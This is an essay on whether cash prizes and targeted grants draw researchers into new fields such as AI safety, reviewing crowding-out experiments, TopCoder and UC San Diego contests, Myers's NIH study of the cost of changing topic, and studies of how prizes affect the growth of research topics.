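Many psychologists believe that a small payment can be worse than none because of crowding out, which happens when paying people reduces the effort they make out of interest or duty. In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solving it in the second session. When the payments stopped, that group spent less of its free time on the puzzle than students who were never paid.

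Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, studied what people do while the money is on offer. At the University of Haifa, 160 students each received 60 shekels, about $17, to spend 45 minutes on a 50-question reasoning test. One group of 40 got nothing more. The other three groups also earned a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Pay Enough* (1998), lists every participant's score.

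| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students scoring below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | None |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | None |

They found a similar pattern among teenagers collecting for charity door to door. Pairs who received no pay collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who could keep 1% of what they raised collected 154 shekels, and pairs who could keep 10% collected 219.

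Gneezy and Rustichini think that offering money changes what people believe an activity is about. Without pay, the students did the test because someone had asked them to or because they liked puzzles. With pay, they compared the effort with the money, and 3 cents was not worth much effort. Other students did not foresee this. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 of them a shekel for each question that a partner answered correctly, and 46 chose to give up a tenth of it to pay the partner. On the scores above, they would have lost both that tenth and the shekels for the additional questions an unpaid partner would have answered correctly.

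The evidence for harm is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both experiments, a gap as large as the one between no pay and low pay would arise by chance 9% or 10% of the time. Much of the gap in the test came from students who barely tried. Among those who scored at least 16, the averages were 33.1 without pay and 30.7 with low pay, a difference that was not statistically significant. The charity result is harder to explain this way, because even the ten best pairs collected less when they could keep 1% (316 shekels, compared with 439 without pay).

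In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the test scores and concluded that some of the low-paid students had refused to take part. They also found that scores varied much more within each pay group than between groups. Ability therefore seemed to matter more than pay, so a research funder has reason to care about who enters as well as how hard they try.

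Later research has not settled the matter. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* describes crowding out as the default theory in psychology and cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which financial incentives reduced performance on interesting tasks. But when Constança Esteves-Sorenson ran a test modelled on the classic experiment, she found no evidence that pay undermined an enjoyable task. She said in The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that earlier studies had used small samples. In *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, Dorner and Lancsar (2023) ran an experiment with members of the public and found support, on average, for a different rule, "pay, but not too much".

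A $50,000 prize is not as insulting as 3 cents an answer, but a contestant with a one-in-twenty chance of winning who works full-time on an entry for twelve weeks can expect about $5 an hour. Such a contestant might do better to think of the contest as an honour than as a job. Crowding out seems a more realistic danger when a sponsor offers a few hundred dollars for help that experts already give for free, such as reviewing papers or reporting flaws. The effect might also appear only after the prize ends. *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* warns that incentives can succeed in the short term and still weaken people's own motivation. None of these experiments tested researchers choosing a topic, so the risk for research prizes is mostly a guess.

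### Strong rivals, vague judges and short deadlines

Newcomers often have to compete with people who already know the subject. In a lottery contest for $50,000 where an expert gets four tickets for each dollar of work and a newcomer gets one, each would do $8,000 of work, compared with $12,500 if they were evenly matched, and the newcomer would win one time in five. The newcomer's average profit would be $2,000 before any switching cost. If learning the subject costs more than that, the newcomer is better off staying out, and the expert can then win with almost no effort.

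The sponsor could divide the prize money in proportion to performance. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) tested this design against a single prize. In the example, the newcomer would receive $10,000 for certain instead of a one-in-five chance of $50,000. This removes the gamble but does not reduce the switching cost, and the judges must be able to measure how much better one entry is than another.

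Entrants also work less if they cannot tell what the judges want. A more general version of the lottery contest, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out, includes a number ε for how strongly a contestant's work affects the chance of winning. Each entrant then spends

x = ε(N − 1)V/N².

If ε is 1, this is the original formula. If erratic judging lowers ε to a half, the twenty entrants spend about $1,190 each instead of $2,375. If ε is zero, the sponsor is effectively choosing the winner at random, and nobody who wants only the money does any work. Contestants may also put their effort into influencing the jury, which counts the same as improving the entry in Corchón's model.

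Wildeford thinks sponsors often believe they have explained what they want when they have not. Good researchers may stay away because they doubt the judges will assess them as they expect, while others waste time, sometimes a lot of it, on unsuitable entries. A reader of his notes roughly guessed that people had spent about 27 hours on each of the 143 entries to the Cause Exploration Prize, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's contest for ideas about where to give. With the judges' time, that came to about two years of full-time work.

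Another reader argued that the criteria should be as vague as possible, because researchers know better than the sponsor which of their ideas are interesting. That is a good reason to leave the topic open, but the sponsor can still tell entrants who the judges are and how they will choose.

A short contest also limits entry mostly to people with a gap in their schedule or a result already in hand. A student halfway through a thesis or a professor with two years left on a grant cannot easily change plans for a deadline three months away. Announcing a series of contests would help, because a researcher who spends $8,000 learning the subject could spread the cost over four attempts, but they would have to believe that the sponsor would still be running the contest in three years.

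### When a small purse is enough

A few thousand dollars can persuade someone who is already close to entering. Entering may take only a weekend, although easy entry also attracts poor work, as AI-written submissions to bug bounty programmes have shown. A student who must choose a course project anyway gives up very little by picking a topic with a prize attached. A researcher whose entry can also become a conference paper can still publish the work if it doesn't win.

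A win may be worth more than the cash to someone without a reputation. Wildeford points out that winners can put it on a CV, and that a contest lets people audition for a job they would not otherwise be considered for. One of his readers suggested that newcomers may see status as their main reward. Another worried about publishing poor work, and said they were more likely to enter when few people would see it. A sponsor could therefore attract some entrants at no cost by naming only the winners.

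These are also the circumstances in which people might have done the work without a prize. Wildeford says one advantage of prizes is that they encourage people to do things "they probably would've been happy to do anyway". A funder who wants additional work has to find people who would have narrowly decided against doing it without the prize.

A small prize may attract few additional entrants. Suppose 100 researchers could enter a contest, and all entrants have an equal chance of winning. Without the prize money, the net value of doing the work ranges evenly from a loss of $20,000 for the least interested to a gain of $5,000 for the most interested, so 20 of them would do it anyway. With a $50,000 purse, about 27 enter. Each can then expect to win about $1,850 on average, which is too little to attract anyone else. The sponsor pays about $7,100 for each of the seven additional entrants. It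 could do better by advertising where many people are almost willing to enter, such as in graduate courses in neighbouring subjects.

### Would a much larger prize do better?

If the sponsor in the same example raised the prize to $500,000, about 55 people would enter, 35 of them additional. Ten times the money would attract five times as many additional entrants, at a cost of about $14,300 each. But they would include people whose work is much further from the topic, who may be the entrants a funder most wants.

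Some people in AI safety have considered far larger sums. In a brief 2022 investigation, Rethink Priorities examined the idea of a heavily advertised prize for hard problems in alignment, with a budget of $10 million to $2 billion. One possible target was to work out everything that happens inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system. The hope was that a huge prize would attract outstanding mathematicians and computer scientists, some of whom would stay in the field, and would make alignment more prestigious.

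The author, who had spent about 16 hours on the question, estimated the effect from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. The author guessed that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, multiplied by seven, and assumed that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much work. That gives 175,000 hours, or about 5% more than people had already spent on AI safety.

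With a $1 billion prize, each of those hours would cost about $5,700. With $100 million, each would cost about $570, if the smaller prize attracted as much work. An industry researcher costs $175 to $250 an hour before stock pay, so spending the $100 million on hiring would buy more than twice as much time. The author also gave a 5% chance that the prize would attract 1.75 million hours, which would cost about $57 each with a $100 million prize. A sponsor pays only if somebody wins, which lowers the expected cost per hour, but the author thought an unclaimed prize could damage the reputation of a young field.

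The Millennium Prizes are an odd precedent for offering a very large prize. By the author's figures, they attracted an hour of work for every dollar of prize money, and mathematicians would have spent many of those hours on the problems anyway. The author later acknowledged that much of the appeal came from academic prestige, which would be hard to copy. The author also doubted that $1 billion would attract many more entries than $100 million, and reported a suggestion that several $10 million contests for different kinds of researcher might work better than one large contest. Some sponsors keep their awards modest to attract talented individuals instead of large companies.

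A very large prize can at least pay for a change of field. If switching costs a professor $200,000, no such professor would enter a $50,000 contest for the money. By the square-root rule, a $1 million prize would attract two of them, $10 million would attract seven, and $100 million would attract 22. In the lottery model, together they would still spend no more than the prize, so a larger prize attracts different people without buying much more work per dollar.

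Rethink Priorities identified the lack of a suitable question as the main obstacle. Alignment researchers did not agree on which problems mattered most, and many candidate problems had no clear test of success. Offering more money would make this worse, since a vague question could waste far more people's time. The plan also relied on funding that had become much less certain by the time the investigation was published.

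Marie Buhl, a colleague of the author, doubted that money would attract the right people. She argued that unless many of the contestants were new to alignment, the prize would only move existing researchers from one alignment problem to another. But established computer scientists probably earn good salaries already and would find it costly to leave their current work. A possible alternative mentioned in the investigation is to offer alignment researchers very large salaries, which would pay for nearly full-time work rather than a few spare hours.

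## Experiments with programmers and prize money

Economists have also tested prizes in real software contests, where programmers wrote code for a sponsor that wanted to use it. The results suggest that a small prize can get people already interested in a problem to do considerably more work on it. They provide much less evidence on whether a prize would lead those people to switch to a different subject.

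### A thousand dollars for twenty programmers

TopCoder is a website that produces software for clients by holding contests among its members. *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2012) describes an experiment in which the site ran a ten-day contest for NASA. The agency wanted an algorithm to choose the contents of a spacecraft's medical kit, which had to be small and light but hold enough to keep an illness or injury from ending the mission. The 1,040 contestants included students, researchers and professional developers.

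Boudreau and Lakhani divided the programmers into online "rooms" of twenty and offered $1,000 to some randomly chosen rooms. In half of these rooms people competed alone, and the top five received between $75 and $500 each. In the other half they worked in teams of five, and the winning team voted on how to share the money. Every contestant, whether or not their room had a prize, could also win an overall prize of $1,000 and a VIP invitation to a Space Shuttle launch. The paper gives the number of prize rooms as 24 in one place and 12 in another, but 24 fits better with its statement that 44% of contestants were in prize rooms.

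People competing alone worked 9.1 hours longer on average if their room had a prize, and team members worked 9.9 hours longer. The average for all contestants was 10.5 hours, so those without a room prize must have worked about six or seven hours and those with one about sixteen.

The sponsor therefore paid between $5 and $5.50 for each additional hour. By the lottery formula, a single $1,000 prize should draw $47.50 of work from each of twenty people, so the money alone justifies nine hours only for someone who values an hour at about $5. Many contestants were probably also working for enjoyment, reputation or the shuttle launch. People in every room had those reasons, so the cash may have worked mainly by persuading people who were already interested to make a proper attempt.

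The size of the effect is uncertain. For people competing alone, the usual 95% range runs from about 5.5 to 12.8 hours. That range is probably too narrow, because Boudreau and Lakhani assigned prizes to whole rooms and contestants could see how others in their room were doing. When they reweighted the solo contestants to match the skills of those in teams, the estimate fell to 6.7 hours.

### Letting programmers choose how to work

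The same experiment tested the effect of letting contestants choose how they competed, which costs a sponsor almost nothing. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the contestants by skill, paired each with a neighbour in the ranking, and picked one of each pair at random. They asked that person whether they would rather compete alone or in a team, and granted the preference. They put the other member of the pair in the same kind of room without asking. The table shows the average hours each group worked.

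| | Not asked | Given their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| In teams | 9.0 | 11.6 |

Across both kinds of room, people who had a choice worked an average of 13.3 hours, compared with 7.8 for those who had none. Among those competing alone, having the choice had about the same effect as the $1,000 prize.

Some people may have worked harder simply because somebody asked what they wanted. Boudreau and Lakhani tested this by looking at the 15% who had no preference, and found that being asked had almost no effect on them. But the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been eight hours in either direction, and all of these people were in teams, where having a choice mattered least. A sponsor could benefit whether people worked harder because they were asked or because they got a choice.

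In *Comment on "The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers"*, the economist Iain Cockburn (2012) questioned the contestants' self-reported hours. He suspected that the best programmers would rather claim to have solved the problem in 90 minutes than admit to 200 hours. Many people had done less than an hour's work, and he wanted to know who they were. He also pointed out that employers care more about results than effort, and thought NASA's engineers had probably solved this kind of packing problem many times already.

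The number of submissions, which TopCoder recorded itself, partly addresses the first doubt. Among people competing alone, those who had a choice submitted code 3.8 times on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. In teams, the average was lower for those who had a choice (1.8) than for the others (2.4), perhaps because members who had chosen to work together coordinated better. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of innovation policy, summarises a 2015 working paper by Boudreau and Lakhani that appears to cover the same contest. According to the summary, cash prizes also doubled problem-solving performance.

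A bigger limitation for a funder who wants new people in a field is that contestants signed up before they knew whether their room would have a prize. The room prizes therefore could not have attracted anyone to the contest.

### Paying students to enter

In *Can Innovators be Created?*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2018) tested whether money attracts participants, using an experiment at the University of California, San Diego. The app-building contest was open to the university's 3,445 engineering and computer science undergraduates and offered prizes of $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000. After two months of emails and newsletters, 103 students, or about 3%, had signed up.

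Graff Zivin and Lyons then extended the deadline by a week and wrote to 1,000 of the students who had not signed up, offering a $100 gift card to anyone who joined. They chose these students at random, except that they included extra women. Another 87 students joined. To get the card, they only had to put their names on the list and agree to receive emails about the contest. The original volunteers also received $100, but they learned of it only after signing up.

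The students then learned that they had from 8 February to 27 May 2017 to design an app that would help people fall asleep faster. They could submit anything from a written plan to working software. The table compares the two groups. The paper's text counts one student among those paid to join, but its tables count that student as a volunteer, and the table here follows them.

| | Volunteers | Paid to join |
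|---|---|---|
| Students | 104 | 86 |
| Studying computer science or electrical engineering | 79% | 60% |
| Submitted a project | 10 (9.6%) | 7 (8.1%) |
| Average rank of submitted projects (7 is best) | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Graff Zivin and Lyons found no statistically significant difference between the groups' results, although the paid students had lower grades and were less likely to be studying the most relevant subjects. They concluded that "innovators can be created" with a payment, but the contest, with only 17 projects, was too small to show whether the two groups were equally good. The data are compatible with paid students being anywhere from ten percentage points less likely to submit than volunteers to six points more likely. At the low end of that range, hardly any paid students would normally submit a project.

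They also suggest aiming such payments at students with high grades. Paid students did better than volunteers among those with above-average grades, but worse among those with below-average grades. However, the best results came from volunteers with below-average grades. Only seven projects came from paid students, so one or two good apps could change the pattern.

The evidence on entry is more useful. A guaranteed $100 attracted students who had passed up a chance at $5,000. This is not very surprising, since the $8,000 in prizes averaged only $42 for each of the 190 entrants, who had to build something to have any chance of winning. But some of the effect may have come from the email rather than the money. No group received the same message without the offer, and some students later said they had not known about the contest, so a reminder alone might have recruited a few of them.

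Most of the students who took the money never submitted anything. The gift cards cost about $8,700, or more than $1,200 for each of the seven projects these students did submit. If a sponsor also had to pay the volunteers, as Graff Zivin and Lyons did, the cost per project would be about $2,700. Only 78 of the 190 contestants answered a survey afterwards, and about a third of those 78 had spent no time on the problem. Among respondents who did not submit, 47% mainly blamed a lack of time and 41% the difficulty of the task.

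Encouragement did not help much either. Graff Zivin and Lyons sent a random half of the contestants four emails meant to build their confidence, with messages about how the contest would help their careers and contribute to sleep technology. Seven of the 94 students who received them submitted a project, compared with ten of the 96 who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance.

A sponsor that wants finished work would do better to pay part of the money when it receives a first draft. A payment for joining makes more sense when the aim is to get people to look at a problem they would otherwise ignore, because a few may turn out to like it.

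### One large prize or ten smaller ones

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021, *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*) tested how to divide prize money in a later software contest with a large life sciences company. They randomly assigned contestants to compete for either a single prize or ten prizes of declining size. Both groups had the same number of contestants and total prize money, so average winnings per contestant were the same and only the risk differed.

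The single prize led to significantly more novel work. It did not reduce output on average, and teams produced more under it than when they competed for ten prizes. According to NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), a summary of the research, contestants took greater risks when only the best entry would be paid. This makes sense, because a safe entry likely to come sixth would win money only in the contest with ten prizes.

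The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Wildeford's advice to spread the money, because he was concerned with whether people enter at all. Graff Zivin and Lyons fixed the number of contestants in each group, so their experiment cannot show which offer would attract more people.

In a separate experiment with two rounds, a single prize produced better ideas than several prizes in the first round. But fewer of its contestants returned for the second round, in which the group with several prizes did better. A company that needs one good product may prefer the single prize, while a foundation trying to build up a field has more reason to care about the second round.

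### A biology problem without the biology

One of the more impressive cases of a small prize attracting outsiders is a 2013 contest, though it was not a randomised test of prize size. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues, 2013) describes the contest, which offered $6,000 on TopCoder for help with an immunology problem. Immune cells make antibody genes by joining short segments of DNA, adding or losing some letters at the joins and changing others. Researchers wanted to work out quickly which segments made up each gene.

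Before announcing the contest, Lakhani and colleagues removed all the biology from the problem. Programmers were given 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining one string from each of three known sets and introducing some errors, and had to identify the three original strings in each. The researchers also built test data and a scoring formula that rewarded accuracy and speed, so contestants could see at once how well their code worked.

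In two weeks, 733 people signed up and 122 submitted code. None was a computational biologist, and only five said they worked in research and development or the life sciences. Thirty of the 122 beat the accuracy of MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health. The three fastest programs could process a million sequences in 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

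Contestants reported 2,684 hours of work, an average of 22 hours each, and the prize money came to about $2.24 per hour. That figure excludes the work of preparing the problem. Lakhani and colleagues declared that one of them was a TopCoder employee and another was its paid consultant when the contest took place. The speed of the programs is easy to check, but neither the speed nor the hours can show how much the $6,000 mattered, because there was no similar contest with a smaller prize or no prize. Regular TopCoder members might have spent the same two weeks on another puzzle.

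The programmers did not have to change subject, either. A few people who understood the biology had rewritten the problem as one of searching and comparing strings of text, which the programmers already knew how to do. Hundreds of them could compete, and win, without learning what an antibody was. A funder could do the same with some questions in AI safety and cyber security. For example, a contest to detect backdoors could supply a set of AI models, some with planted triggers, and score programs on how many they find. This is harder when much of the research is working out what the question should be.

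### How many rivals

A larger prize usually attracts more entrants, and the extra competition can affect how well people do. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied the effect of competition using records of 9,661 TopCoder contests on 645 problems. They relied on the site's practice of giving the same problem to several groups of different sizes at once, and did not experiment with prize size either.

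Contestants generally did worse when they had more rivals, as Taylor's model predicts. The best entry declined less in quality than the others, because each additional contestant added another chance of an unusually good solution. For routine problems, the loss of effort outweighed this benefit, and larger contests produced worse winning entries, but adding rivals improved the winning entry for problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, where nobody could be sure of the right approach.

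Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants who were randomly assigned to 755 contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A crowded contest on a hard problem may therefore produce an excellent winner while discouraging the newcomers the sponsor hoped to attract. A funder could hold a separate contest for people who have never published on the subject, which would at least spare them from competing with experts.

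### Effort on a set task and choice of topic

All of these contests set a task and measured how long people worked on it, whether they submitted anything, and how good the submissions were. The longest contest lasted less than four months. None of the five main studies reports what its contestants worked on afterwards.

At the NASA contest's price of $5.50 per additional hour, $50,000 would buy about 9,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. But the contest bought only about nine hours from each contestant, so spending $50,000 in the same way would mean recruiting about 1,000 people. They could write and test many short programs, but they could not replace four or five researchers who spend a year learning a subject and deciding which questions are worth asking.

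The first nine hours are also likely to be the cheapest, because a programmer can fit them into evenings and weekends without giving up a job or research project. After several weeks, the contest competes with paid work, and the programmer may need far more than $5 an hour to continue. The NASA experiment compared a $1,000 prize with no prize, so it cannot show how quickly the hourly pay needed would rise.

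The contests are also fairly old. TopCoder held its NASA contest before the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, and the San Diego students built their apps in 2017. Programmers can now use AI models for much of this kind of coding. That probably makes it easier to enter a contest on an unfamiliar subject, but hours of work are now a worse measure of what a sponsor gets.

Researchers could adapt the San Diego design to study whether students change topics. Because Graff Zivin and Lyons offered the $100 at random, researchers could compare the later courses, research projects and jobs of the 1,000 students who received the offer with those of students who did not. The comparison would have to include students who ignored the offer, since those who joined may already have been more interested in that kind of work.

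The effect would be hard to detect, however. Even if joining the contest raised a student's chance of later working on sleep technology by ten percentage points, a remarkable result for $100, the average for the whole group would rise by less than one point, because only 87 of the 1,000 joined. If 2% of the other students went into the subject anyway, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A convincing test would need several thousand more students, or an offer that many more of them accepted, and would have to follow them for years. As of 2026, nobody appears to have run one.

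## What scientists' careers show about the price of changing topic

Grant and publication records cover scientists' whole careers, unlike the contest experiments, so economists can see who moved to a new subject and whether they stayed. Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School has used these records to estimate the cost of such a move.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies biomedical scientists who apply for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH grants pay for projects that scientists devise themselves, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. These targeted calls usually offer $2 million to $3 million in total. Scientists can ignore them and keep applying for ordinary grants, so their decisions provide some evidence of how much money it takes to get them to change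 subject.

### Inferring a price from who applies

Myers first had to measure how close each scientist was to each call. He compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using a formula that the US National Library of Medicine uses to compare articles. In simplified notation, Myers gives the similarity of two documents a and b as

Sim(a, b) = Σ λ(a, j) × λ(b, j) / f(j),

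added up over every topic j. The frequency f(j) is how often the topic turns up in the literature as a whole, and λ(a, j) is larger the more often it turns up in document a. Two documents therefore score highly if they both dwell on something unusual. If one topic appears in one article in 100 and another in one article in 10,000, sharing the rarer topic adds 100 times as much to the score.

Myers measured how far applicants had moved by comparing their proposals with their earlier work. People who didn't apply had no proposal to compare, so Myers used the applicants to work out how distance from a call translates into distance moved, then predicted how far the non-applicants would have had to move.

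In his model, a scientist applies if the expected value of the grant exceeds the cost of entering, which includes adjusting their research. The value depends on the money available and on how many rivals are likely to apply. Nobody can observe the cost directly, but it affects who applies. If a scientist is equally likely to answer a $2.5 million call close to their work and a $10 million call somewhat further away, the extra distance must cost them about as much as the extra money is worth to them.

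Larger calls attracted more applicants, but money mattered much less than how close scientists already were to a call's topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the paper, says that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

### Four times the money for a small step

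Myers's main result is a ratio. To make up for a move one standard deviation further from a scientist's earlier work, NIH would have to offer about four times as much money. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the distances between old and new projects vary.)

That move is smaller than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in that species would be a more typical one. The team would want the fourfold increase to choose the typical project over the close one, even though few outsiders would call that a change of subject.

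Earlier versions of the research gave the price in dollars. The abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), equates the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year. In a 2019 article for the London School of Economics, Myers estimated that a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%. The published abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", but the appendix keeps the ratio, which is safer to use than the dollar figures.

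An extra $1 million a year would quadruple the funds of a laboratory that starts with about $333,000. If willingness to move depends on the percentage increase in funds, a guaranteed $50,000 would move such a laboratory about a tenth as far as the extra $1 million would. A one-in-twenty chance of $50,000 would move it about 0.5% as far. These figures are only an extrapolation, because Myers did not study sums this small.

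Scientists often change their work by 30%, presumably because their own results lead them somewhere new, but getting them to go where a funder wants is expensive. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, said the calls could "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Scientists may have neglected some of these fields because they dislike them, which would raise the price of moving. Pressure from Congress may lower it, since lobbyists tend to favour diseases where the science is promising. A foundation that wants work on an unpopular AI safety problem is in much the same position as NIH staff trying to fill a gap.

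### What happened when the grants ran out

Myers also examined whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists later published. Panels organized by type of science review NIH proposals, but separate institutes fund the research, and most of them cover particular diseases. An institute with more money can fund a proposal that another would have to reject. Myers could therefore compare equally good proposals with different chances of funding, and separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant.

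Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years, about as long as a large NIH project grant usually lasts. Myers suspects a lasting change would take much more money.

The effect may have faded partly because a few losing applicants revised their proposals, submitted them for ordinary grants, and reached the same subject later. Everyone in the comparison had applied to a call, so it cannot show whether the announcement alone changed anyone's plans. Still, these grants were worth many times a typical prize, and the redirection they produced was mostly temporary. A contest winner who is paid after finishing the work has even less obligation to continue.

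Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. In the 2018 draft, Myers had instead judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

He was surprised that funders almost never pay researchers just to change direction. They expect the money to produce papers, even though learning the new subject may be the main obstacle. A foundation could instead pay for the two months that the database professor in the earlier example needed to learn about backdoors.

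### Changing subject without a laboratory

Biomedical scientists have a practical reason not to change topic, because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist who moves from databases to software security can usually keep the same computer, although experiments on large AI models may need a lot of expensive computing time. Changing topic is therefore probably cheaper in computing than in biomedicine, but scientists who move also give up expertise, contacts and work they like.

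Mathematicians need almost no equipment, so their careers give some idea of how much the other obstacles to changing topic matter. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, with 43 other mathematicians who had won major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited. The choice between such people can be fairly arbitrary. The medal goes to people under 40, and Oded Schramm's *New York Times* obituary says he would almost certainly have won one if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

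Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in fields far from the author's usual ones. Afterwards the share rose to 10% among the contenders and 25% among the medallists. Stephen Smale won the medal partly for his work in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. He later laid mathematical foundations for chaos theory and contributed to biology and economics.

A paper in an unfamiliar field took an extra 0.16 to 0.23 years, or 8 to 12 weeks. At the rate used in the earlier example, that much of a professor's full-time work would cost about $29,000 to $41,000. Researchers who aren't among the best mathematicians in the world could well take longer.

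Changing fields also helps explain why the medallists published about 24% fewer papers a year than expected from their earlier record and the contenders' output. Borjas and Doran estimated that the medal led to 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields. At 0.2 years each, these papers would take 12% of a medallist's time, enough to explain about half the decline. The medallists may have spent some of the rest on leisure.

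The Fields Medal comes with only $15,000, less than many computer science prizes, but winning it was followed by a large and lasting change in what medallists studied. The cash can hardly explain this change. Medallists get job offers and research funding, and failing in a new field does little harm to their reputation. They also chose their new subjects themselves, often far from the work that had won them the medal. Likewise, a foundation that makes an AI safety researcher famous could make it easier for them to leave AI safety.

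More recent research suggests that, in most of science, changing topic reduces the impact of a researcher's work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work across millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the less impact their new work had. Some may have moved because their old line of research was failing, and might have done badly wherever they went, but the study also found a penalty when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject.

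Nobody appears to have repeated Myers's estimate for computer scientists, but they do change subject in large numbers when they see a good reason. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin, much of the field adopted neural networks within a few years. The results and the jobs that followed were probably the main attractions. Switching was also easier because many researchers could apply the new method to problems they already knew, instead of having to learn a new problem as well.

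### Research money and personal cash

Prize winners may be able to spend their winnings on personal expenses such as a house, which scientists cannot do with an NIH grant, so a dollar of prize money could be worth more to them than a dollar of research funding. But a grant pays for the students and equipment that produce papers, and papers lead to promotion.

Suppose a professor values each dollar of research funding at ten cents of personal income. The extra $1 million in Myers's draft would then be worth $100,000 to them. With a one-in-twenty chance of winning a contest, they would need a $2 million prize to match that. If they valued each dollar of funding at one cent, the prize would have to be $200,000. Surveys in which professors choose between different grants give some idea of what research funding is worth to them, but how they value it relative to prize money is unknown.

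Grants also help researchers change direction by letting a professor hire a doctoral student or colleague who already knows the new subject. The professor can then redirect a research group without learning everything personally. Funders such as the Alignment Project, a British-led programme for AI safety research, can pay for such hires in advance.

### Subjects that grow after a prize

A prize may influence people who never compete for it. In *Steering Science with Prizes*, a podcast about research on innovation, Clancy says that joining a new field is risky until enough other researchers have joined, because researchers need colleagues who will review and cite their papers. A well-known prize could help by drawing researchers' attention to the same subject at once.

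The best evidence comes from Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They linked each prizewinner to every subject on which that person had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 subjects from about 2,900 awards between 1970 and 2007. They compared each subject with five others from the same discipline that had no prizewinner. The five had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures including papers, citations and newcomers.

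The gap between the prizewinning subjects and their matches opened the year after the prize and kept widening. The gaps reported earlier, 40% in papers and 37% in newcomers, are from the tenth year, and the averages over the decade were about 24% and 23%. By the tenth year, the prizewinning subjects had also kept 55% more of their existing researchers and had 47% more of the most cited scientists in their discipline. However, only about 60% of the prizewinning subjects outgrew their matches.

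Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper, so they had no earlier research to leave behind. This fits Myers's finding that established researchers give up a lot when they change topic. A sponsor that wants to build up a field may get more for its money by attracting students who are choosing a first topic than by persuading professors to change theirs.

Juries may pick subjects that are about to grow anyway. Matching on ten years of growth only partly rules this out, because jurors are experts who hear about promising results before they show up in publication counts. A breakthrough could also cause both the prize and the growth. Jin and colleagues, who describe their results as non-causal, found that subjects grew more when the prizewinning work was recent. This would happen if prizes attract researchers, but also if juries are quick to reward breakthroughs.

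Prize money made little difference. About 45% of the prizes came with cash, and after Jin and colleagues adjusted for other features of the prize, cash was associated with a citation gap only 1.9% larger. Research grants don't seem to explain the growth either. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the number of grants stayed roughly flat after the prize. The comparison covers only one agency, but it suggests that recognition mattered more than money. A new foundation announcing a contest cannot easily buy the recognition that a respected jury gives a leading researcher.

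Computing may have more room for a prestigious award than many other subjects. In *The "Missing Nobels"*, Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 international science prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. Computer science had relatively few of these for its size, while physics, mathematics and the life sciences had many. New prizes can become prestigious, since a third of today's top prizes began after 2000.

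Attention to one group of researchers can also reduce attention to others. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), which found that researchers working on topics close to a prizewinner's lost citations. In fields that had previously received little attention, the extra interest in the prizewinner made up for the loss. This is mildly encouraging for a sponsor who wants to support a neglected subject.

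### Medals at farm shows and bonuses for papers

One way to address the objection about juries is to study prizes whose subjects followed a fixed schedule. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for farm machinery, and for part of its history it set the categories by strict rotation, so it could not favour the machines attracting the most interest that year. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied nearly 2,000 of its awards and 15,000 entries from 1839 to 1939 in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*.

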